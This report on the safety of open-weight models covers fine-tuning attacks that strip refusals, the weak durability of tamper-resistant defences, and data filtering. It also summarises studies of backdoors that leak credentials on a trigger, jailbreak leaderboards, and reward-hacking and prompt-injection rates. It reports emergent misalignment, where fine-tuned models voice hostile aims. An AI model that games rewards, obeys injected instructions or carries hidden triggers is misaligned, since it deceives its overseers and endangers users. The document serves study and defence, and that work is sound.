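Developers of tamper-resistant safeguards have often reported much better results than these. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers often claim their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while in other researchers' tests the best safeguards resisted several hundred. Each team had chosen its own attacks and measures, so nobody could compare the claims. TamperBench is a set of common tests intended to make such comparisons possible.

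Hossain and colleagues ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attack. The team measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They measured usefulness with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

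For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one with the highest harm score among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. A model that originally scored 59% therefore had to score at least about 53% after the attack. This limit excludes attacks that make the model much less capable. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harm score fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, and a model that impaired would be little help with a dangerous project.

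Even with this limit, at least one attack raised each model's harm score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with prompts like those used to evade refusals, was typically the most severe. One variant produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as severe, at 0.81 to 0.82, so an evaluator who ran only that attack would have reached nearly the same conclusion. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less.

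The second finding is that post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw model into an assistant and usually teaches it to refuse, did not consistently make models harder to corrupt. It helped slightly in the Qwen3 family, where the finished 4-billion-weight model averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its raw counterpart. In the Llama 3 family, the finished models usually scored higher than the raw ones. The two kinds of Llama refused about equally often after tampering, but the finished ones wrote better answers. Post-training had also taught them to be helpful, and the tampering did not remove that ability.

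Third, current defences mostly fail. The published TAR model's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama's, the largest improvement among the five. But it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the difference to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. They also applied seven defences to three different models. Four of the seven changed the average harm score by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability and still left harm scores of 0.70 or more.

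A further experiment helps explain why defences look better in the papers that introduce them. The team tuned two defences to withstand a deliberately weakened attack, with few steps and mostly harmless data. Under this attack, one of them, Booster, reduced the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, neither defence kept any model's score below 0.82. A paper that reported only the first result would be accurate but would badly mislead readers about the defence.

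Larger models resisted attack no better in a smaller set of trials. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 under an attack that brought the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83. These scores measure how willingly and convincingly a model answers, not whether the answers would work. They are strong evidence about refusals and support OpenAI's decision to assume that refusals would disappear, but how much harm a model can do without refusals depends on what it knows.

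### Leaving the material out of the training data

If unlearning only hides knowledge, developers might do better to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used the unfiltered text for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for the others.

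Their filter worked in two stages. First, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of the text passed this stage, which took almost no computation. A small language model could then be used to select which flagged documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

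The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions from WMDP-Bio. A model can do well on the original test without knowing any biology, since picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

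O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but remained well below the unfiltered model. For comparison, the researchers had added circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods in earlier tests, to the unfiltered model. They estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as the safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

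The two approaches were about equally effective against prompts, and they worked best together. The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, which they expected to help. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the test's vocabulary.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall decline in the filtered model's general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. However, they left virology and medical genomics out of their measures of harmless knowledge because the two subjects overlap so much with WMDP-Bio. The finding therefore does not extend to all legitimate biology, and a virologist might well find the filtered model less helpful.

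The 10,000-step figure may not hold in general. It comes from the safeguard's own developers, and TamperBench does not provide an independent check because it covers only refusals. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which is long by the standards of this research, but OpenAI's hypothetical adversary for gpt-oss had a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The models were also weak, so there was less knowledge to keep out. The team stopped improving the unfiltered model when it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, while the original Llama in the experiment by Che and colleagues scored 70%.

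### When the user supplies the missing information

Models trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer, which is one reason the two methods complement each other. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text, every safeguard failed, alone or in combination.

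A hosted model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. A company could train the model without dangerous material and give only approved scientists access to a database of that material. If the weights are open, anyone can connect the model to a search engine or a folder of papers.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues considered this a modest problem. They reasoned that the model would add little, since anyone able to give it the right documents could read them without its help. Casper said in the University of Oxford's announcement that the filtered model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training.

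O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he writes that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture". He says his earlier argument relied too heavily on the chatbots of 2025. He knows how to program and still gains a great deal from AI agents that run his experiments day and night, so he sees a clear difference between having information and having an assistant that can act on it. This objection becomes stronger as models improve at long tasks. A reader of his posts also objected that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing facts from general chemistry and biology.

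Results from larger developers differ. O'Brien reports that Anthropic's results were similar to his and that OpenAI's were negative. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini also suggested that filtering gave little protection, perhaps because the biology OpenAI left in the training data was enough for a large model to learn the subject. O'Brien calls for public experiments at several model sizes, which would help settle the question.

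### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

Filtering dangerous biology out of training data works as well as it does partly because the subject has its own vocabulary. Few documents about cooking or contract law mention several pathogens. Offensive cybersecurity is harder to separate from ordinary programming. A programmer looking for the line that makes a program crash is doing much the same thing as an attacker looking for a line to exploit, and both need to understand memory, networks and permissions. A filter strict enough to remove the attacker's skill would probably remove some of the programmer's, and coding is among the main reasons people pay for these models. O'Brien has said that removing offensive skills without harming ordinary software engineering is plausibly difficult, but that he once thought the same about biology.

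The largest attempt so far dates from October 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the three-trillion-weight class, and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found that hacking material was present in both the text used in the middle phase of training and the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning. It removed the material from both and kept general coding.

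Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these measures. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

Taken at face value, the published figures show a real but small effect. K3.1 Pro fails about twice as often as the unrestricted version, but it still solves roughly nine tasks for every ten the unrestricted version solves. It also outperforms its predecessor, Kimi K3, whose refusals had not stopped it from attempting attacks in tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. So the filtering slowed the growth of hacking ability from one release to the next without reversing it. By contrast, the biology experiment ended with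 models that performed close to chance. Some of the difference may come from the overlap between hacking and coding, and some from the size of the model or the thoroughness of the filter. The published figures do not separate these explanations.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. That standard is easy to meet while closed models are ahead, and an open model that meets it could still be the best hacking tool anyone can run without supervision.

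The comparison also leaves out tampering. Moonshot tested the model as trained, but buyers of computing time will be able to train it further. The kind of material it lacks is publicly available, since Xiaomi released a collection of cybersecurity training tasks along with its own models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that training a model with nine billion weights on these tasks raised its score on a cyber test from 31.3 to 47.0. The test tasks resembled the training tasks, which probably exaggerates the gain, and the experiment was not designed to study filtering. OpenAI's cyber training, by contrast, barely helped gpt-oss. A model whose developer deliberately withheld such training may gain more from it than one that has already had plenty.

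### What an evaluator may credit

Refusals should barely lower a risk assessment's estimate of harm from an open-weight model, at least where the harm comes from people willing to look for a modified version. Suppression after training is plausibly effective only when people use a model through services its developer monitors, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that made the filtered models.

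Claims that a safeguard resists tampering need closer examination because they may not hold for attacks beyond those originally tested, as happened with TAR. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) presented TAR as the first method to remain robust under the attacks the paper considered. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) examined such claims. O'Brien and colleagues summarise its finding that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Che and colleagues also cite the second paper as evidence that attackers can easily undo defences designed to withstand tampering.

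A durability test can overstate how well a defence works in at least two ways. The attacks may be too weak or too few, as with Booster, or the defended model may score low on dangerous questions because it has lost the ability to answer questions at all. Even a thorough set of fine-tuning attacks may miss weaknesses that other attacks exploit. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning raised the attack success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

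An evaluator can guard against these errors by measuring the model's usefulness before and after the attack, trying many settings, and asking people who did not build the defence to attack it. Evaluators should also combine attacks, since people misusing the model can do the same. To see how much this matters, suppose the developer of the invented open model from the background, which solves 40 of 100 harmful tasks without safeguards, had filtered its training data.

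| What testers do to the filtered model (all numbers invented) | Tasks solved | Apparent credit for filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 30 |
| Fine-tune it on the missing material | 18 | 22 |
| Supply relevant documents | 30 | 10 |
| Both | 36 | 4 |

The developer could truthfully report that filtering prevents 30 tasks, but against a capable group it prevents only 4. For a hosted service, the full 30 would still count against amateurs, who cannot fine-tune a model, because every user has to get past the safeguards separately. With open weights, one skilled person can fine-tune the model and publish the result for amateurs to download. Filtering therefore only delays amateurs, and how long depends on how soon someone capable takes an interest.

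By this standard, an evaluator could not yet credit K3.1 Pro with the whole 9.5-point difference that Moonshot reports. Someone would first have to train the published weights on the missing kind of task, give the model suitable tools and reference material, and repeat the comparison with the unrestricted version.

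## Models changed by ordinary users and through fine-tuning services

Many people fine-tune models for legitimate reasons. For example, a law firm may want a model to draft in its house style, or a hospital may want one to know local procedures. These users usually rely on the safety tests the developer published for the original model. Researchers have known since 2023 that those results may not hold even after well-intentioned fine-tuning.

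### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of their training sets were deliberately harmful. Others were ordinary instruction-and-answer datasets, such as Alpaca, which developers commonly used to improve how well models follow instructions. The team sent each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, and calculated the share that received the worst grade.

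After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share of these requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and nearly sixfold, from 5.5% to 31.8%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Deliberately harmful data raised the share far more. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the increase but did not entirely prevent it.

A later paper from an overlapping group, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), offers an explanation. Refusal training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer. An opening apology leads to a refusal, but once the model starts to answer helpfully, little in the weights stops it from continuing. Fine-tuning on helpful answers shifts those opening words, even when all the answers are harmless. When the researchers limited how much fine-tuning could change the first few tokens,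 the models kept more of their refusals.

Harmless fine-tuning in TamperBench and in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues showed that newer models have the same weakness. However, TamperBench kept only the most harmful of its training settings, so its scores show how badly harmless fine-tuning can go rather than its usual effect.

Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance from October 2026 that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its task performance, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A law firm that checks only whether the modified model drafts better contracts would see the improvement but miss any weakening of its protections.

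### Fine-tuning services for closed models

When a company fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the developer keeps the weights. It can inspect the training data, test the resulting model, filter its inputs and outputs, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it said it would screen customers' data with its moderation software and GPT-4.

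Screening the data works against customers who submit openly harmful examples. It could not have prevented the damage from Alpaca, which contains little that a filter would flag. It can also fail against customers who hide their intent. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on data in which each example looked harmless, and the model then complied with harmful requests 99% of the time. The developer therefore also has to test the finished model and keep its filters running.

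Those filters are the main advantage of a hosted modified version over an open one. Suppose a closed model can solve 60 of 100 harmful tasks, its refusals stop half of the attempts, and the host's filters stop four in five of the rest. People misusing the model can then complete 6 tasks. If fine-tuning removes the refusals but leaves the filters working, they can complete 12. If they could download the weights and run the model with neither refusals nor filters, they could complete all 60. A developer that offers fine-tuning should therefore report how its fine-tuned models behave both with and without the filters, since a test of the standard service covers neither case.

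### Emergent misalignment

Testers can check for lost refusals fairly easily because they know which requests a model ought to refuse. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody thought to test. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known demonstration. It used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

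The training data was entirely about programming, but the model's behaviour also changed on other subjects. The team asked it open-ended questions, for example about its wishes or what to do when bored. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, which here means they expressed hostile aims or gave malicious advice. Some argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, showed the same effect less often.

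Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about an assistant that would slip in flaws nobody asked for.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o still refused most harmful requests, unlike models that the team had deliberately trained to comply. An evaluator who reran only the original refusal tests might well have passed it. In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a trigger. That model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so ordinary questions would not have revealed the change.

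The effect has since appeared in many other models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models with as few as half a billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. The version of their paper that Betley and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

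The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on flawed code mainly teaches it what sort of character to play. It would then play that character on other subjects too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for patterns of internal activity that grew stronger during this kind of fine-tuning. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", was strongest in text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it artificially made a well-behaved model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

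If the explanation is right, examining a model's internal activity could reveal a change that testing with prompts does not. Someone who has downloaded the weights can do this, but a customer of a fine-tuning service has to rely on the developer to do it.

It is much less clear how often ordinary fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment. The 20% figure comes from selected questions and training data in which every example was flawed. A company's old code probably contains some security flaws but also much sound code, which should weaken the effect. The figure is not a forecast for such a company, but it is a good reason to ask a modified model about subjects outside its training data.

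### Lost safeguards and gained capability

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to help with harmful tasks, more capable of doing them, or both. The two changes matter to different people. The table below continues the invented example of an open model that can solve 40 of 100 harmful tasks when its refusals are removed. As released, it refuses nine in ten of them.

| Version (all numbers invented) | Share refused | Tasks solved by someone who uses it as it is | Tasks solved by someone who removes the refusals |
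|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 4 | 40 |
| Fine-tuned, weaker refusals | 60% | 16 | 40 |
| Fine-tuned, more capable | 90% | 5 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned, both | 60% | 20 | 50 |

Weaker refusals quadruple the number of tasks a casual misuser can get help with but give a determined misuser nothing new. Added capability gives the determined misuser ten more tasks and barely changes the casual misuser's total. A retest that measures only refusals would miss the added capability, which is the more serious change when the assessment already assumes that skilled people will remove the refusals.

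A small amount of fine-tuning can make a model much more capable. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre processors. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the original model solved 8 and the fine-tuned model solved 15. The fine-tuned model solved 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer before answering.

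Gains like this probably depend on how much the developer has left undone, as the contrast between cyber training on gpt-oss and on Xiaomi's small model suggested.

Capability can also rise while the weights stay the same. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on real bugs in published software. It fixed 1.3% of them when given relevant files and asked to write a fix. The same model fixed 12.5% when it had software that let it browse the code, edit it and run tests. A rule that requires new tests only when the weights change would not have covered this more than ninefold increase.

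In March 2024, ARC Evals, now called METR, published guidelines meant to anticipate such gains in the first evaluation. Under them, evaluators estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of later improvement, partly because someone might fine-tune an open or stolen model. Evaluators sort the model's failures by how easily someone could fix them. They should repair "spurious" failures, such as a refusal, a badly formatted answer or a broken tool, or count them as successes. They should try to fix "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, on practice tasks but leave them in the final score. Some habits fall in between because they help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the model runs out of time.

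This procedure gives an evaluator a safety margin that covers modest changes by later users. But its developers had not yet used it for a full evaluation and described their recommendations as informed guesses. The *s1* result also shows that real failures can be hard to distinguish from easily fixed ones, since poor mathematical reasoning looks like a real failure, yet 1,000 examples fixed much of it.

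The margin must also allow for other companies' models. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that the outputs of closed models with strong safeguards can help raise an open model's harmful capability, even when the outputs themselves are harmless. Assessing each model separately would miss this, because the closed model gives no harmful answers and testers measure the open model before anyone has improved it. An open model's assessment therefore depends partly on which closed models are available, and it can go out of date when a better closed model appears.

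### What an organisation can check before using a model

Companies that have never built a model increasingly have to deal with these problems. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* cites a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies said they plan to use more open-weight models over the next year. The bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from closed models to Chinese open-weight ones.

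A company that changes an open-weight model takes over work that a closed model's developer would have done. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance for such companies. Help Net Security reports that the guidance groups 30 types of risk under five headings: bias, content, cybersecurity, data protection, and the way people and AI interact. The two companies argue that a system's risk depends on its use and surrounding safeguards as well as its openness. Both have a commercial interest in the spread of open models, but they acknowledge in the guidance that a developer can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere once others hold the weights.

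The guidance's main advice is to "establish provenance before behavior", that is, to find out where a file came from before testing what it does. Someone may have fine-tuned, compressed or repackaged the model before it reached the user, and dropped some of its safeguards. The guidance recommends cryptographic signatures. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the file still has that fingerprint. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. If a model has no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an unresolved risk.

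Behavioural tests cannot replace this check, because a hidden change may affect the model's behaviour only in conditions that the tests never create. Help Net Security describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model. When the model ran inside a coding tool and the trigger was present, it leaked the project's credentials. Separately, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. Loading a model file can itself be dangerous. Researchers at F5 Labs point out that files in Pickle, a common format for models, can run hidden programs when someone opens them.

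A signature shows that a model file is the one its publisher signed, but not that the publisher's training was sound. Any change to the file, even a legitimate one, invalidates the signature. If a company downloads a compressed copy made by a volunteer, the original's signature will not match, and the volunteer's signature shows only who made the copy. The company then has to trust the volunteer, compress the original itself, or test the copy as a new model.

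The guidance also advises companies to watch for new variants, changes to the sites that distribute the model, new methods of misuse and newly reported weaknesses once a model is in use. Retraining a model takes time, so Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend surrounding it with controls that a company can update quickly, such as input filters, checks on outputs, access limits and human oversight. In effect, the company becomes the host and has to build its own version of the filters that a closed model's developer would run.

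In December 2026, NVIDIA released tools to go with this advice. Its Model Risk Bench combines the shared list of risks with tests and further training to correct the weaknesses the tests reveal, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports. This should make it cheaper to test a modified version. It also tempts companies to train a model on the kind of question later used to evaluate it, so they would be wise to keep some tests out of training.

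### How models behave as delivered

Companies also need to know how well a model behaves before they fine-tune it. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study for Cisco, tested eight open-weight models for weaknesses that might affect later fine-tuning and use. Success rates for attacks spread over several turns of conversation ranged from 25.86% against Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT to 92.78% against Mistral Large-2, according to ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’*. The comparison is not quite even, since Gemma-3-1B-IT is tiny and much less capable than the others. But two companies that fine-tune different open models in the same way may start from very different levels of protection.

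In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of open and closed models. It has 17 tests, 12 of them new and developed with NVIDIA. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. Another measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model processes. CAISI also calls this agent hijacking. The table combines results from iAfrica and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

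| Model | Weights | Reward hacking, 25 scenarios (%) | Compromised within 15 injection attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Closed | – | 2.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Closed | – | 2.5 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8 | – |
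| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Open | – | 64.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (NVIDIA) | Open | – | 94.3 |

Open models were generally easier to hijack. The gap is large, although it would be smaller in percentage points for a single attack. If the 15 attacks succeeded independently of one another, Nemotron's 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attack and Argon's 2.3% to less than 0.2%. The cumulative figure is more useful for a company whose agent reads email from strangers, because an attacker can usually try more than once.

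Moonshot had removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's 64.7% result is consistent with Moonshot's claims, since an agent that is bad at hacking can still be easy to hijack, but a company could easily mistake one kind of safety for the other.

Open and closed models divide less clearly on reward hacking. The seven best-performing models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and open models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did even worse, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Google made both the models that best resisted hijacking and the one with the highest reported rate of reward hacking. Closed weights alone do not make a model behave well, and training choices probably explain much of the difference.

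Closed models also differ greatly in how well they resist deliberate misuse. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the non-profit ran the same 1,500 attacks, combined from publicly known techniques, against four closed models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one for Grok cost about $58, while more than $14,200 of searching found none for the two strongest models. The result of comparing an open model with a closed one therefore depends on which closed model is chosen.

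Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. NVIDIA helped to develop many of the tests, but its own model came last on prompt injection, which makes favouritism towards NVIDIA unlikely. A more important limit is that the tracker compares products as their developers deliver them. A closed model's score may partly reflect protections outside the model, while a downloaded model has only those built into its weights. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says that companies hosting an open model themselves need to know whether it behaves reasonably by default. The tracker's results apply to the original model, so these companies have to test it again after fine-tuning.

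Results for one model also don't reliably predict results for another. In an earlier competition to hijack AI agents, attacks that broke weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones, according to Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know*. The company published 95 attacks that succeeded against a large Qwen model but failed against every closed model in the competition. Attacks that broke the most robust models were more likely to work across models, so testers who want one set of attacks for many modified versions should include some of them.

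### When to test again

A model can need new tests even when its weights haven't changed. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, improved with better software. The triggers for retesting below are based on the evidence about fine-tuning, added tools and provenance.

| What has changed | What may be different | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has fine-tuned the model or merged it with another | Refusals, general behaviour, capability | Refusals, open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, and dangerous skills close to the new training |
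| Someone has compressed the model | Refusals | Refusals, alongside the usual check of task performance |
| The model has new tools or agent software | Capability, exposure to hidden instructions | Dangerous skills with the tools in place, and resistance to hijacking |
| The file comes from a new source | Possibly everything | The signature first, then the full set of tests if it is missing or does not match |
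| A better training method or a stronger closed model has appeared | What others could turn the unchanged model into | The worst case, after new fine-tuning |
| The model has a new purpose or new users | The harm that the same behaviour can do | Behaviour in the new setting |

A full evaluation after every small adjustment would be too expensive for most companies. They could instead run a short, fixed set of tests each time and move to the full set when a score shifts by more than a preset limit. The short set should include questions unrelated to the fine-tuning, because emergent misalignment shows up there. For the fifth trigger, the developer is in a better position than its customers to do the testing. ARC Evals similarly recommends having another team try to improve the model substantially, and later comparing the model's actual capabilities with those the first evaluation projected.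 If they exceed the projection, the safety margin was too small.

No one can apply such a list to every version of a popular model. By July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues. Even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others, so a simple average over all of them would mean little. Evaluators have to choose a sample based on what they want to know.

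To learn what ordinary users encounter, evaluators should give more weight to the versions that people use most. If a model has 5,000 published versions and 50 of them account for most downloads, testing those 50 and a random selection of the rest would give a good picture of typical use. Evaluators could group the rest by original model, size and type of change, then sample from each group so that they don't miss merged or compressed versions by chance.

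Random sampling is a poor way to find the most dangerous version. If 50 of the 5,000 versions were dangerous, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them more than half the time, and a sample of 300 would miss them all about 5% of the time. But if only one version were dangerous, a sample of 300 would have a 6% chance of including it. Evaluators looking for the worst case should instead search for versions that were trained on data about hazardous subjects, are advertised as not refusing requests, or score unusually high on general tests for their size.

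Descriptions can be wrong or missing, so a quick automatic test of every version that is cheap enough to run would help find candidates. Methods for this kind of monitoring are still immature. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates techniques for tracking and reducing the risks of open-weight models, but the ratings are its researchers' best guesses. Even a thorough search of public sites cannot find the versions that people keep on their own machines.

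## Government measurements of how far open models trail closed ones

Nobody can test every modified version of an open model, but governments can measure how capable the best open models are and their capability lag, meaning how long ago closed models reached the same level. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag at four to seven months in cybersecurity. In May, CAISI, its US counterpart, had found that one leading open model was about eight months behind across several subjects.

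The lag gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models can break into a certain kind of network, defenders with access to those models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can run an equally capable model without a host's safeguards. Some defenders benefit less from this period than others, as Hugging Face found when hosted models blocked its requests.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the release date of an open model and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. On a general index of AI ability, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag applies only to a score of 51, and the lag at 60 will be unknown until an open model reaches that score.

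### The UK study of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was the institute's first public analysis of the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because each may have been the most cyber-capable open model when it was released.

The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, each covering a particular skill such as finding software flaws, attacking websites or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit technical people who know little about security, 25 need one to three years of experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

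The second test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must carry out 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded how far it got on average.

| Open model | Test | Closed models it was compared with | Lag |
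|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step range | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step range | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's overall figure of a four-to-seven-month lag fits GLM-5.2 well, but V4-Pro did worse on the cyber range. It scored below Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models for cyber work even then.

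GLM-5.2 matched its closed counterparts at all four difficulty levels, though the expert-level match is less certain because that level had only eight tasks. On the range, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell from such a stall whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

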